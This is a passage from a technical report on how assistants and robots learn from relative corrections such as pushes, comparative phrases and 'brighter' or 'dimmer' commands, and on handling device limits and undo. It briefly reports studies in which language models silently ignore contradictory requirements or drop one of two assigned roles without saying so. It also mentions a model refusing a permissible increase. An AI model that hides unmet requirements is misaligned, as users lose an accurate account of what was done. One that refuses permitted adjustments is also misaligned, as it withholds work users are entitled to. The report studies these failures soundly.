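If the improved option has more of some feature, the weight of that feature goes up by the difference. The user never has to give a score or find the best option.

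The analysis assumes that the user's satisfaction U is itself a weighted sum of these features. It also assumes that each correction closes at least a share α of the gap between the option shown and the best option y*:

U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α · (U(y*) − U(y)).

If the option shown is worth 60 points, the best is worth 100 and α is 0.25, the user's version must be worth at least 70. The algorithm doesn't need α as an input.

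Under these assumptions, the average gap between what the system shows and the best option has an upper bound that shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds halve the bound. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that no algorithm can beat this rate in general. The bound is looser when α is small. Corrections that fall short of the assumption add a penalty, which persists if such corrections continue. These results describe long-run behaviour, so they guarantee little about a session with five corrections.

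People don't always improve the result. In search records from 16 students, the order inferred from their clicks was better than the original for about 60 percent of queries and worse for about 10 percent. For most of the rest, the clicks left the order unchanged.

After a spoken command such as "lower", the agent has to imagine the improved version itself. It should imagine a small change, since a large one could overshoot and be worse than no change at all.

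### From pushes to weights

Robots that work near people usually treat a push as a disturbance. The arm gives way, then returns to its planned path when the person lets go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, treat the push as evidence about the reward weights θ instead. Their robot repeats four steps:

1. Plan the best path ξᵣ for the current weights.
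2. When the person pushes, bend the path smoothly in that direction. The bent path ξₕ stands for what the person wanted.
3. Compare the features of the two paths and update the weights: θ ← θ + η(Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ)), where η is a learning rate.
4. Plan a new path with the new weights.

Step 3 is the preference perceptron with a learning rate, except that the robot constructs the improved version itself.

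The last step saves the person work. In a simulation, a robot carried coffee over a laptop that the person wanted it to avoid. When the robot only bent its path in response to pushes, each push fixed one stretch of the path. A robot that also learned from the pushes avoided the laptop by itself after four. Weights also apply to places the person hasn't corrected yet, so a robot that learns to stay close to one table will stay close to the next one too.

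Ten people then corrected a real robot arm that tilted a cup or carried it too high or over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from their corrections than when it returned to its old path. They rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7 when it learned and 1.7 when it didn't. But they didn't find it more predictable when it learned (4.7 against 4.9), perhaps because one push can change the whole remaining path.

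Later methods kept this idea but changed what counts as a correction or how much the robot relies on it. Some track how uncertain the weights are. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) also lets the person rearrange the scene instead of pushing the robot.

### When a push changes two features

Suppose a robot carrying a cup knows two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One is closeness to the table, f₁, and the other is distance from the person, f₂. Detours have a cost, so the robot maximises

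R = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ − ½(f₁² + f₂²).

With this formula, the best path always has feature values equal to the weights. The robot starts with weights of 0.2 and 0.5. The person wants 0.8 and 0.5, meaning a lower cup at the same distance. Each time they push the arm down, they raise closeness to the table by 0.3 but also accidentally pull the arm 0.1 towards themselves. The learning rate is 1.

| After | Robot updates both weights | Robot updates only the feature that changed most |
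|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.5 |
| First push | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Second push | 0.8 and 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.5 |

Both robots now carry the cup at the right height. The one that updated both weights also carries it too close to the person, who has to push it away again. Yet each push was an improvement, and the first closed 72 percent of the gap in reward. A correction can therefore satisfy the perceptron's assumption and still teach the robot something the person didn't mean.

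The right-hand column follows Losey and colleagues' *one-at-a-time* rule, which assumes that each push is meant to correct only one feature, though the next push may correct a different one. The rule works only if the features are on comparable scales. If the robot measured height in millimetres and tilt in degrees, height would nearly always show the largest change.

A simulated person who tended to pull the robot's arm towards their body had to correct the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 for the robot that updated everything. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two rules did equally well.

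A study with 12 real people gave a more mixed result. When both the cup's height and its angle were wrong, the one-at-a-time rule ended with weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, the robot using this rule preserved the angle better but learned the height less accurately. In both tasks it made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned, but they didn't push for less time or with less force. They knew which rule the robot was using, which may have affected how they pushed and what they reported.

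The rule can fail in two ways. If a push brings the cup 0.10 closer to the table but accidentally pulls it 0.15 towards the person, the robot learns only the accidental movement towards the person. If someone deliberately lowers the cup and moves it away in one push, the robot ignores one of the two changes.

Words can settle both cases. If the person says "lower", the robot should update only the weight for height, and if they say "lower and further away", it should update both weights. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines pushes with language. In one manipulation task, the error in the learned weights was 0.102 with pushes alone and 0.044 with pushes and words. A version that updated the weights from language alone did about as well, at 0.043, but its language model had also received details of the push. The result shows that words help the robot interpret a push, but it doesn't show that the robot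 can do without the push.

### When no known feature explains the correction

So far the robot has had a feature for everything the person cares about. Suppose it has none for the angle of the cup, and someone twists the robot's wrist to stop the coffee from spilling. The twist also lowers the hand a little. The robot can interpret the correction only through the features it has, so it infers that the person wants the cup closer to the table.

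Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, multiply the update by p, the probability that the known features explain the correction:

θ ← θ + η · p · (Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ)).

If the twist brings the hand 0.1 closer to the table and p is 0.2, the weight for closeness rises by 0.02 instead of 0.1. (The published formula has a minus sign because its weights measure costs. A developer who mixes the two conventions will teach the robot the opposite of every correction.)

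To estimate p, the robot works out the gentlest push that would have changed the known features as much as the person's push did. Someone who wants the hand lower will push roughly straight down, so their effort will be close to this minimum. A twist that happens to lower the hand takes far more effort than necessary, which suggests that the person had something else in mind. Bobu and colleagues calibrated this measure on pushes of known purpose from 12 people.

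They then had another 12 people correct the robot. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, scaling the update brought its behaviour closer to what the person wanted, and participants reported less unintended learning. When it had the feature, they found no significant difference, so scaling the update had no clear disadvantage in these tasks.

The method stops the robot from learning the wrong thing without teaching it what the person wants. It can also fail to detect a misunderstanding when features are correlated. In a related test, people guided the arm along paths that kept a cup away from their bodies, a feature the robot didn't have. Some of these paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and from those the robot confidently inferred that the laptop was what mattered. A high p therefore doesn't prove that the robot has understood. A low p over several corrections is more useful, because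 it is a sign that the agent should ask what the person is trying to change.

The answer may give the robot a new feature. Earlier systems for editing features through language could only add them, so over a series of corrections the list became too long or too specific. The system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) can also broaden a narrow feature or hide an irrelevant one. For example, after "keep away from my laptop" and "and my phone", a robot could replace the laptop and phone features with one for electronics.

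### Why the first push can mislead

Even a robot with the right features can misread a push that is only half of a correction. In the grocery bag example from the start of the report, Li and colleagues had two robot arms carry a nearly full bag toward a wet area on the right of a table. The person wants the bag in a container on the left, without hitting a hat or some cabinets on the way. The person can push only one arm at a time, so the first push has to stretch or squeeze the bag, and a second push, on the other arm, restores its shape.

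A small example shows how this misleads the robot. Suppose the person either cares about the bag's shape ("careful") or doesn't ("careless"), and the robot initially treats both as equally likely. On each of two turns, the person can push arm A or arm B one notch to the left, or do nothing. Every notch is worth 1 point to either kind of person. A careful person also loses 2 points for every notch by which the arms are out of line.

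| Position of the arms | Reward if careful | Reward if careless |
|---|---|---|
| Neither has moved | 0 | 0 |
| One has moved one notch | −1 | 1 |
| Both have moved one notch | 2 | 2 |
| One has moved two notches | −2 | 2 |

This example assumes that people choose an option with probability proportional to e raised to its reward. The person pushes arm A. A careful person would do that 21 percent of the time and a careless one 42 percent, so the probability that this person is careful falls from 50 to 33 percent. Then they push arm B. If the robot treats the second push as a separate choice, the probability rises to only 53 percent, because the first push still lowers the estimate.

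Now suppose the robot compares the whole sequence, A then B, with the nine sequences the person could have chosen, and scores each by adding the rewards after both turns. The probability that the person is careful becomes 65 percent. The first push looked worse than doing nothing, but it was part of the best sequence available to a careful person.

Li and colleagues score a sequence of K corrections with a formula they call the *accumulated evidence*:

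D = Σ δᴷ⁻ᵗ R(ξₜ, θ) − γ Σ ‖aₜ‖².

Both sums run over the corrections t from 1 to K. Here ξₜ is the path after correction t, aₜ is the push, δ reduces the importance of earlier corrections and γ sets how heavily effort is penalized. The first sum counts the intermediate paths as well as the last one, because people also want to avoid crushing the groceries before the robot reaches a good path. The second lowers the robot's confidence in any weights under which the person would have gained nothing by pushing. The example above used δ = 1 and γ = 0.

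The robot then calculates the probability of each candidate set of weights:

P(θ | corrections) ∝ P(θ) · e^(D − D*(θ)),

where D*(θ) is the highest score that any sequence of K corrections could have reached with those weights. Without this term, weights that make every path look good would have an unfair advantage. Finding D* means searching over both when and how to push, so the robot does this in advance for each candidate and looks up the answer during the task.

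Using only the best sequence loses some information, but real arms allow far too many sequences to add them all up. In the two-arm example, this shortcut would give 50 percent instead of 65, because pushing A and then B is also as good as any other sequence for a careless person.

Nine people corrected the real arms in five trials each. The experimenters told them what to aim for, and the robot had to identify the matching weights from three candidates.

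| What the robot learned from | Accuracy | Spread across participants |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sequence | 82% | ±22 points |
| The final path only | 53% | ±13 points |
| Each correction separately | 31% | ±27 points |

Treating each correction separately was no better than guessing, which would be right 33 percent of the time with three candidates. It sometimes favoured the right weights at first, then lost them as more corrections arrived. Inferring the goal from the final path worked better, but that path never showed everything the person wanted. The person could move only one arm at a time, so some stretches of the path had the right distance from the obstacles and others had the right bag shape. A robot that waits for the final path also can't improve during the task.

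The size of the advantage is uncertain because each accuracy is based on only 45 answers, of which 37, 24 and 14 were correct. A real user's weights also won't come from a list of three. Another test, in which fifteen people steered simulated robots in a web browser, suggests that the extra computation is worthwhile when people's corrections leave more unfixed. With one robot, the final path was about as informative as the whole sequence, because people could fix nearly everything. With two robots that had to keep formation, the final path was much less informative than the whole sequence.

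Developers can check their logs for how often people follow one correction with another that repairs its side effect. In these pairs, the second correction partly reverses a change made by the first. If they are common, the agent should interpret the two corrections together.

### Comparisons in words

Pushing works only if the person can reach the robot. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, instead use typed comparisons such as "move farther from the stove". They train a model to represent each motion as a point in a many-dimensional space and each sentence as an arrow in the same space. Each training example is a pair of motions with a sentence describing how they differ, and training turns the sentence's arrow to point from the first motion towards the second. The examples don't show which motion anyone would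 prefer, so the model learns what the words mean before it learns what a particular person wants.

The arrow pointed the right way in 85 percent of new examples from one simulated environment and 83 percent from the other. Training keeps every arrow's length close to 1, so the length can barely distinguish "slightly farther" from "much farther". An agent that needs to interpret such degree words should probably handle them separately.

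Yang and colleagues use the arrows in two ways. The first is a memoryless rule that chooses the stored motion whose difference from the current one best matches the latest sentence. Over 15 rounds in simulation, it improved the motion but didn't reach the best one, because it could loop back to earlier motions.

Suppose a robot can make a fast motion close to a hot pan, a slow motion far from it, or a medium-speed motion at a medium distance. If the user says "farther from the pan", the robot picks the slow motion. If the user then says "faster", it goes back to the fast one. It never tries the medium motion, because one of the others always matches the latest correction better.

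The other method learns a reward function from every sentence so far. Let φ be the point for the motion the person saw and ψ the arrow for their sentence. The method imagines an improved motion at φ + ψ and adjusts the reward function r so that this motion probably beats the original:

P(improved motion is better) = e^(r(φ + ψ)) / (e^(r(φ + ψ)) + e^(r(φ))).

The method also assumes that the person chose the most useful correction. Someone who says "farther from the pan" could have said "faster" but didn't, so distance is probably the bigger problem. Because the method still uses "farther" when the person later says "faster", it can select the medium motion.

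Ten people tried the method on a real robot arm that had to take a spoon from a wall without passing over a pan. Each gave 20 rounds of comments and, separately, 20 rounds of choices between two motions. Learning from comments scored 23.9 percent higher on average, and each round took 11.3 percent less time, even with typing. Nine people found the comments time-efficient, compared with one for the choices. However, eight found the choices convenient, compared with six for typing.

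The user study compared comments with choices but did not compare the reward learner with the memoryless rule, so the evidence for using the whole history comes from the loops and from simulations in which the learned reward function eventually identified the best available motion. Average ratings for the language version dipped between the fifth and tenth rounds, though this may be chance with so few people. The model can interpret comments only about objects that appeared in its training data, so it may not be able to use "farther from the kettle".

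### Keeping old corrections useful

A history of corrections helps only if the old ones are still true. With the lamp, a bound such as "above 40" stayed true longer than a suggested value such as "go to 50". COACH-type methods store suggested values.

CLIC, a method from Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, extends such bounds to many dimensions. It turns each relative correction into a set of acceptable actions. The set is roughly a cone that starts just beyond the robot's action and opens in the direction of the correction. The tip lies at

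a + ε · e · h,

where a is the robot's action, h is the direction of the correction, e is its assumed size and ε is a number from 0 up to 1. For a lamp at 40 with e = 10 and ε = 0.2, "brighter" allows everything above 42. Another setting controls how wide the cone opens.

Suppose a robot's hand stops above a table and the person says "left". After some training it stops 10 cm further left, and the person says "up". Each correction defines a cone that extends 45 degrees to either side of the stated direction. For simplicity, the cone's tip is where the hand was when the person gave the correction. A target 12 cm to the left of the hand's first position and 6 cm above it lies inside both cones, so the two corrections are consistent.

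A method that stores suggested points 5 cm away would have one point 5 cm left and another 10 cm left and 5 cm up. Their average is 7.5 cm left and 2.5 cm up, so if the robot trained on both points equally, the old correction would pull the hand back to the right, away from the target.

In theory, the robot can keep intersecting the sets until only good actions remain. For this to work, three things must hold:

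- The robot must keep trying actions inside the current overlap.
- The person must have some chance of correcting each bad action.
- Every set must contain at least one good action.

A robot rarely meets exactly the same situation twice. CLIC therefore trains a neural network to move probability into each set and relies on the network to treat similar situations alike. Each update stays close to what the robot already does, because a set also contains bad actions. A version that treated all the actions in a set as equally good did much worse.

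One wrong correction could permanently exclude the right action, as it could with interval halving in the lamp example. CLIC reduces this risk by making the boundaries gradual, so an action just outside a cone loses only some of its probability.

The width of the cone also affects success. In one simulated task, Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues turned every correction 45 degrees away from the right direction. Success dropped when the cone's full opening was below 90 degrees, because the cone could miss the right action. When the directions were accurate, success dropped above 120 degrees because the cone excluded too few actions. A sensible starting point is an opening at least twice the largest expected error in direction.

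With relative corrections from a simulated teacher, CLIC averaged a 93 percent success rate across four tasks, compared with 39 percent for a neural-network version of COACH. Part of this gap comes from CLIC's more flexible type of network. A version of CLIC with a simpler network, closer to COACH's, averaged 65 percent and did worse than COACH on one task. Another version searched for good actions in a ball around the suggested point. It did very well when the teacher showed the exact action but never succeeded with relative corrections, because the right action usually lay outside the ball.

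The simpler version also worked on real robots. One robot learned to catch a swinging or moving ball, a task too fast for a person to demonstrate easily, from occasional corrections to its hand or gripper. By the end, it caught the ball on the first attempt 40 percent of the time and always within two attempts. For pouring, the teacher first took control of the arm, then switched to relative corrections once the robot was roughly right. The success rate rose from 60 percent in the 26th episode to 90 percent by the 41st.

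CLIC learns nothing while the person stays silent. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses some of the information in that silence by comparing the robot's actions leading up to a correction with one another. It also compares the robot's behaviour before and after the correction. For example, a robot might treat its actions as getting steadily worse until the person stepped in, but this is only a guess, since people also react late or get distracted.

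### What may carry over to the next task

Losey and colleagues point out that people's preferences differ and can change between tasks and even from day to day. Someone who kept a full cup away from their laptop may not mind an empty one passing over it. The agent therefore shouldn't keep everything it inferred, but keeping some of it will save the person from repeating themselves.

| What the agent inferred | Keep it for the next task? |
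|---|---|
| What a phrase such as "farther from the pan" means | Yes, also for other people, if the objects are familiar |
| How accurately someone pushes, or how often the agent mishears them | Yes, for the same person and device |
| That a missing feature, such as the cup's angle, can matter | Keep the feature, but not necessarily its weight |
| A weight the person corrected on purpose | As a first guess, for the same person and a similar task |
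| A weight that changed by accident, or with a low p | No |
| A set of acceptable actions | Only in similar situations |
| A path the person bent by pushing | No, if the objects may have moved |

These are design judgements, as none of the studies above tested them across tasks. For a weight worth keeping, the agent can start between the learned value and the default:

θ_start = (1 − λ) · θ_learned + λ · θ_default,

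where λ, as with the lamp, is the probability that the wish has changed. In the cup example, the learned weight for closeness to the table was 0.8 and the default was 0.2. With λ = 0.5, the next task starts at 0.5. Someone who still wants the cup low then needs one push instead of two, and someone who wants the default height can also get it with one push. If the first correction in new tasks keeps reversing the same weight, λ is too low for that weight.

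## What to do at a limit

The update rules for lamps and the learning rules for robots assume that the agent can change the controlled quantity as much as the person wants, but sometimes it can't or shouldn't. A lamp at 100 can't get any brighter, and a massage robot may be able to press hard enough to hurt someone. The right response depends on what kind of limit the agent has reached.

### Four kinds of limit

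A *hardware limit* is the most or least a device can physically do. A *safety limit* is one that someone has set short of what the device can do. For example, Wang and colleagues cap their robot's speed at 0.1 metres per second. A *feasibility limit* comes from another condition that must hold, such as shares of a budget adding up to 100 percent. A *soft limit* is one the agent can cross, but only by giving up something of value. For example, shortening a summary further may mean cutting essential facts.

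| Kind of limit | What the agent may negotiate |
|---|---|
| Hardware | Not the limit itself, but other ways to serve the same purpose |
| Safety | Nothing, though it can say who is able to change the setting, if anyone is |
| Feasibility | What else gives way |
| Soft | Whether to cross the limit, and what to lose |

Amazon's *Alexa.ErrorResponse Interface 3* makes similar distinctions for devices, with separate error types for a value outside the device's range, a value that could damage the device, a cooking time too long to be safe, and thermostat settings that are too close together.

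A thermostat can reach a feasibility limit when its heating and cooling settings must stay a minimum distance apart. Suppose it heats the room below 20 °C and cools it above 23 °C, and the two settings must stay at least 2 degrees apart. If someone says "warmer" and the agent's step is 2 degrees, raising the heating setting to 22 would leave a gap of only 1 degree. The agent could raise it to 21 instead, or raise it to 22 and move the cooling setting to 24. Amazon lets the thermostat include the minimum gap in its error message, so the agent can work out both options and offer them.

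When an agent increases one share of a total, it has to decide which other shares to reduce. Suppose a team spends 60 percent of its time on research, 30 on maintenance and 10 on training, and the manager asks for "more research". If the agent adds 10 points to research and keeps the other two in proportion, the split becomes 70, 22.5 and 7.5. Taking the 10 points back for "less research" restores the original split. But if research reaches 100 percent, the other two fall to 0, and the agent can't restore their proportions unless it saved them. The model in Tabach's test sometimes refused an increase at 89 percent, but the need to add up to 100 doesn't justify a refusal while the other shares are above zero.

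An agent shouldn't treat repeated requests as permission to cross a safety limit. Someone who says "harder" five times to a massage robot at its maximum force has given no new evidence that more force is safe. The agent also shouldn't suggest a way around the limit, such as pressing for longer, if that could cause the injury the limit is meant to prevent.

### Clamping and what it loses

The simplest response is clamping:

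x′ = min(100, max(0, x + step)).

Amazon's *Speaker 1.0* requires a volume change that would pass a limit to stop at that limit. A speaker at 20 that receives a change of −30 goes to 0, and one that receives +90 goes to 100.

Clamping can stop opposite commands from cancelling out. If the speaker is at 20, a change of -30 lowers it by only 20 points, to 0. A change of +30 then raises it to 30 instead of back to 20. To restore the old volume, the agent has to remember it, which the next section covers.

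Whether the agent should mention that it stopped at the limit depends partly on what the person asked for. If a speaker is at 85 out of 100 and someone says "louder", going to 95 or 100 does what they asked. If they say "up by 30", the agent can make only half the change and should tell them. Amazon's *volumeDefault* flag lets a speaker tell the two cases apart.

Under Google's *BrightnessRelativeCommand*, clamping a lamp's brightness to 0 turns it off, and raising it above 0 turns it back on. Tuya, a smart-home company, explains in *Why does the lamp turn off when I use Amazon Echo* (2024) that a voice command to reduce the brightness lowers it by 25 percent, so a lamp at 25 or below goes to 0 and turns off. If the lamp was at 20 and the next "brighter" adds 25, it comes back on at 25.

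Matter, a smart-home standard, avoids this problem by offering two commands. In the *Matter 1.2 Application Cluster Specification* (Connectivity Standards Alliance, 2023), the plain Step command stops at the device's minimum level and leaves the light on, while StepWithOnOff turns the light off when it reaches the minimum. By default, a lamp that is off ignores plain Step. An agent should therefore use plain Step for "dimmer", so that it never switches the lamp off, and StepWithOnOff for "brighter", because that command can switch the lamp on.

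Declining a correction is better than clamping it to the limit when a partial change could mislead the person. Suppose someone asks for a stew to cook "four hours longer", but the oven can safely run for only one more. If the agent adds one hour without saying so, the person may go out and come home to undercooked food. The agent should say that only one more hour is possible and ask whether to add it.

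### Windup

An agent can clamp a lamp's brightness correctly at 100 and still go wrong if it keeps a running total of the requested steps. Suppose the lamp is at 95 and the person says "brighter" three times, with a step of 10. The total rises to 125 while the lamp stops at 100. The next two "dimmer" commands only lower the total to 105, so they have no visible effect.

| Command | Running total | Lamp if the agent uses the total | Lamp if the agent stores the value reached |
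|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| "brighter" | 105 | 100 | 100 |
| "brighter" | 115 | 100 | 100 |
| "brighter" | 125 | 100 | 100 |
| "dimmer" | 115 | 100 | 90 |
| "dimmer" | 105 | 100 | 80 |
| "dimmer" | 95 | 95 | 70 |

Many automatic controllers add up the error over time and push harder as the total grows. They can overshoot after reaching a limit, a problem control engineers call *integrator windup*. If a car with cruise control meets a hill too steep for its engine, the controller keeps adding up the missing speed even though the throttle is already fully open. The total gets so large that the throttle stays open after the car has regained its set speed, and the car goes too fast.

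The agent should store the value the device actually reached and measure the next step from there. Amazon's volume rule makes this easy by requiring the speaker to report its final volume after every adjustment. If a device can't report its state, the agent should keep its own total within the known limits. Controllers often remove any excess beyond the limit gradually, because a noisy measurement could otherwise cause a sudden reset, but a lamp's agent can remove it all at once.

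One advantage of the running total is that three "brighter" commands followed by three "dimmer" commands return the lamp to 95. But people usually judge each result before speaking again. If the agent stores the value reached, someone who wants 90 gets it with one "dimmer". With the running total, the first two "dimmer" commands seem to do nothing, and the next two take the lamp to 95 and then 85, skipping 90. Storing the value reached still doesn't make the lamp any brighter. *Integrator Anti-windup*, a University of Illinois lecture on control systems, points out that preventing windup stops the overshoot but can't remove the physical limit.

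The step size can wind up too. PEST's stepping rule, described earlier, enlarges the step when someone keeps giving the same command. If the lamp starts at 95 with a step of 10, four "brighter" commands raise the step to 40, although the lamp has moved only 5 points, to its limit of 100. The first "dimmer" then halves the step to 20 and drops the lamp to 80. To prevent this, the agent shouldn't enlarge the step after a command that the limit blocked.

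### Smaller steps near the limit

Instead of stopping suddenly, the agent can shrink its steps as it approaches the end of the scale. The remaining-room rule does this, but its steps don't reverse exactly. Equal steps in *log-odds* do. For a share p between 0 and 1, the log-odds are

L = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The agent adds a fixed amount to L for "more", subtracts the same amount for "less", and converts L back to p with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

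At 90 percent, the log-odds L is about 2.2. Adding 0.5 to L gives 93.7 percent, and adding another 0.5 gives 96.1 percent. Two steps down from there return to exactly 90 percent. At 50 percent, the same 0.5 step makes a much larger change in percentage points, raising the value to 62.2 percent.

The drawback is that the steps soon become too small to notice. The person in the earlier brightness example notices only changes of at least 10 percent of the current level. At 75, they need a step of 7.5 points and get 8.2, but at 80 they need 8 and get only 6.8, so they see little change in the top fifth of the scale. They may keep repeating "brighter" as if the lamp had reached its limit, but they get no message about a limit.

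Log-odds steps make more sense for shares and probabilities, which people usually read as numbers. Raising a project's share of a team's time from 90 to 93.7 percent cuts the time for everything else by more than a third, even though the change looks small.

Rounding can bring windup back. If a lamp accepts only whole numbers and the agent stores the exact log-odds, five "brighter" commands at 99 raise L from 4.6 to 7.1. The lamp then stays at 100 through the next three "dimmer" commands. The agent can avoid this by capping L at the log-odds of 99 percent. If the person should also be able to reach 100, the agent can switch to clamping once the next step would be too small to notice, but then steps at the end of the scale no longer reverse exactly.

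This table compares the three responses for a lamp at 95. The step is 10 points, or 0.5 in log-odds.

| Response | After "brighter" | After a following "dimmer" | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp | 100 | 90 | part of the change is still useful |
| Log-odds step | 96.9 | 95 | small changes near the end matter |
| Decline and explain | 95 | 85 | a partial change could mislead or do harm |

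For an ordinary lamp or speaker, clamping to the limit is the best default. Declining the request would leave the last 5 points unused, and the user would probably not notice the log-odds step of 1.9 points.

### What "more" at the maximum means

If the lamp is at 100 and the person says "brighter" again, the hidden target may lie beyond the limit. The Bayesian rule from earlier can't represent this, because it considers only targets from 0 to 100. "Brighter" at 100 counts equally against all of them, so the probabilities stay the same. The agent needs one more possibility, that the target is above 100.

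Suppose the agent gives this a probability of 10 percent beforehand and assumes that 10 percent of commands point the wrong way. After the first "brighter" at 100, the probability becomes

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 percent.

After a second command, it is 90 percent. This calculation assumes that the person knows the lamp has heard them. If they think it missed the first command, the second is only a repeat and adds little. This is a good reason for the lamp to mention the limit straight away.

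If the person says nothing more at 100, the agent still can't tell whether they are satisfied. With a tolerance of 2, their target could be anything from 98 upwards, so the agent shouldn't store 100 as their preferred brightness. If someone later fits a bulb that is twice as bright, the old 100 corresponds to about 50 on the new scale, and the person may want more than that. A record of "at least as bright as the old lamp at full power" would still be true.

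Changing a different quantity may also give the user what they want. Someone who wants more light to read by might be happy to have the ceiling light on as well, or the lamp moved closer to the page. Someone who keeps asking for more volume may be struggling to make out the dialogue in a film, in which case subtitles could help more. Bobu and colleagues had their robot rely less on a person's push when the features it knew about explained that push poorly. An agent that gets repeated requests at a limit should be similarly cautious, because the quantity it has been changing may not be the one that matters to the user.

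### What to report and offer

When a command reaches a limit, the agent should:

1. Give the current value and say that it is the limit.
2. Explain the reason if the person can do something about it, such as turning off a child lock.
3. Offer one alternative that fits the likely purpose, but wait for an answer if it affects anything else. Turning on the ceiling light could wake someone.
4. Record the step requested, the step taken and the kind of limit.

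If the person repeats the command, the agent should ask what they need the extra light for instead of giving the same reply again.

Device interfaces restrict what the agent can tell the person. Google's *Errors and exceptions* gives a fixed spoken sentence for each error, including when a device is already at its highest setting, a temperature is outside a locked range, or child safety mode is active. A successful command can also carry a warning, such as a low battery, but none of the listed warnings covers a change that stopped partway. A lamp that brightens from 95 and stops at its maximum of 100 can therefore report only success, and the person first hears about the limit when they ask again. The agent could mention it sooner by checking the brightness the lamp reports.

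In Amazon's error format, the free-text message is only for logs, and Alexa doesn't share it with the customer. To explain a limit to the customer, the developer has to choose the right error type and fill in the optional field for the valid range.

For many devices, the agent can check the limits before it acts. In Amazon's general interface for settings such as fan speed, each device declares its minimum, its maximum and the step to use when the user doesn't give an amount. The agent can then tell when the next "faster" will be the last one possible.

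Language models often fail to mention that a request can't be met in full. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing tasks with contradictory requirements, such as an email of exactly five sentences that must also have at least ten. When a task contained one or two contradictions, GPT-4o wrote an answer without mentioning them 97.5 percent of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet told the user about them most often, in 45 percent of cases. This included 36 percent where it asked for clarification and 9 percent where it chose a solution itself. Yet when asked directly to detect contradictions, it scored 87.3 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

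Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, found a similar gap when they told five small and mid-sized models to play two opposing roles at once, such as a risk-seeking and a risk-averse adviser. When the models were asked whether the roles were compatible, 96 percent of their answers mentioned a conflict. When they carried out ordinary tasks in those roles, only half did. In 45 percent of the task answers, the models followed one role and dropped the other. Of the answers that looked like compromises, 35 percent leaned towards one side.

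Opposing roles are only loosely similar to a numerical limit, and most of the models in *ConInstruct* are now old. Still, both studies suggest asking the model in a separate step, before it writes anything, whether it can meet all the requirements. Neither study tested this as a remedy. Ordinary code can check numerical limits more reliably.

At a soft limit, the agent should tell the user what they would lose by going further. Suppose a summary is down to 310 words, 300 of which are needed for essential facts, and the user says "shorter". The agent can cut the 10 spare words and then say, "This is as short as I can make it without losing facts. To get to 250 words, I'd cut either the dates or the prices. Which matters less?"

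## Going back: undo, opposite commands and partial retreat

Someone who dislikes a change can ask the agent to go back in several ways, and these don't all lead to the same value. Suppose the lamp has gone from 40 to 50, 60 and 70 in response to three "brighter" commands, and the person now makes one of these requests:

| Request | What the agent does | What it needs on record | Lamp goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
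| Cancel the last change ("undo that") | Restores the value from before that change | The value before each change | 60 |
| Move the other way ("dimmer") | Takes a new step in the opposite direction | The current value and whatever the update rule stores | 60 or 65 |
| Retreat part of the way ("back off a bit") | Gives back a share of the last change | The values before and after that change | 65 |
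| Return to an earlier state ("as it was at the start") | Finds that state and restores it | All earlier values, with a mark where each run of commands began | 40 |

If "brighter" has just raised a lamp from 60 to 70, "dimmer" lowers it to 60 with a fixed step of 10, or to 65 if the agent halves its step on a reversal. With the fixed step, "undo that" and "dimmer" give the same result, so this test can't show whether the agent has a working undo. A better test is to turn the lamp down by hand from 70 to 30 first. "Undo that" should then restore 70, while "dimmer" should lower the lamp to 20.

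In programs that store only one change, a second "undo" cancels the first, which would send the lamp back to 70. Someone who says "undo" twice to a lamp more likely wants to go back another step, to 50.

After three "brighter" commands, "put it back" could mean undoing only the last one, which returns the lamp to 60, or all three, which returns it to 40. If the commands came within a few seconds, the person may think of them as one change and want 40. The starting point is also unclear, because it could be the value before the first "brighter" or the value when someone switched the lamp on that morning. The agent can treat the first command after a few minutes of silence as the start of a new run, and say which value it is restoring so that the person can object.

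When the agent restores an old value, it should usually keep what it has learned since. If it returns the lamp to 60 but forgets that 70 was too bright, the next "brighter" will take the lamp to 70 again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) applies the same idea to language agents, giving an agent a tool that returns it to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. The exception is a misheard command. If the person said "dimmer" and the agent heard "brighter", "undo that" cancels the command as well as the change, so the agent should delete anything it inferred from the misheard command.

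The agent can also infer from "undo", but not from "dimmer", that the person prefers 60 to 70. If being too bright bothers them as much as being too dim, their target is probably below 65. From "dimmer" at 70, the agent can infer only that the target is below 68.

### When opposite steps cancel

People often use the opposite command as an undo, but this works only if the two steps cancel:

| Steps | Path from 50 | Back to 50? |
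|---|---|---|
| Add 10, then subtract 10 | 60, 50 | yes |
| Double, then halve | 100, 50 | yes |
| Add 20%, then subtract 20% | 60, 48 | no |
| Multiply by 1.2, then divide by 1.2 | 60, 50 | yes |

Adding and subtracting 20 percent fails because 20 percent of 50 is 10, but 20 percent of 60 is 12. A pair of such steps multiplies the value by

(1 + p)(1 − p) = 1 − p²,

which is less than 1 in either order. Each 20 percent pair therefore loses 4 percent, and ten pairs take the lamp from 50 to about 33. The proportional rule from earlier avoids this by dividing on the way down.

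Even steps that cancel mathematically can fail to cancel on a real device. If a lamp accepts only whole numbers and "dimmer" divides by 1.25, both 42 and 43 become 34. No rule for "brighter" can restore both values from 34 alone. Clamping loses information in the same way, and halving the step on a reversal deliberately prevents the steps from cancelling. An agent that hears "undo" should therefore restore a saved value instead of calculating an opposite step.

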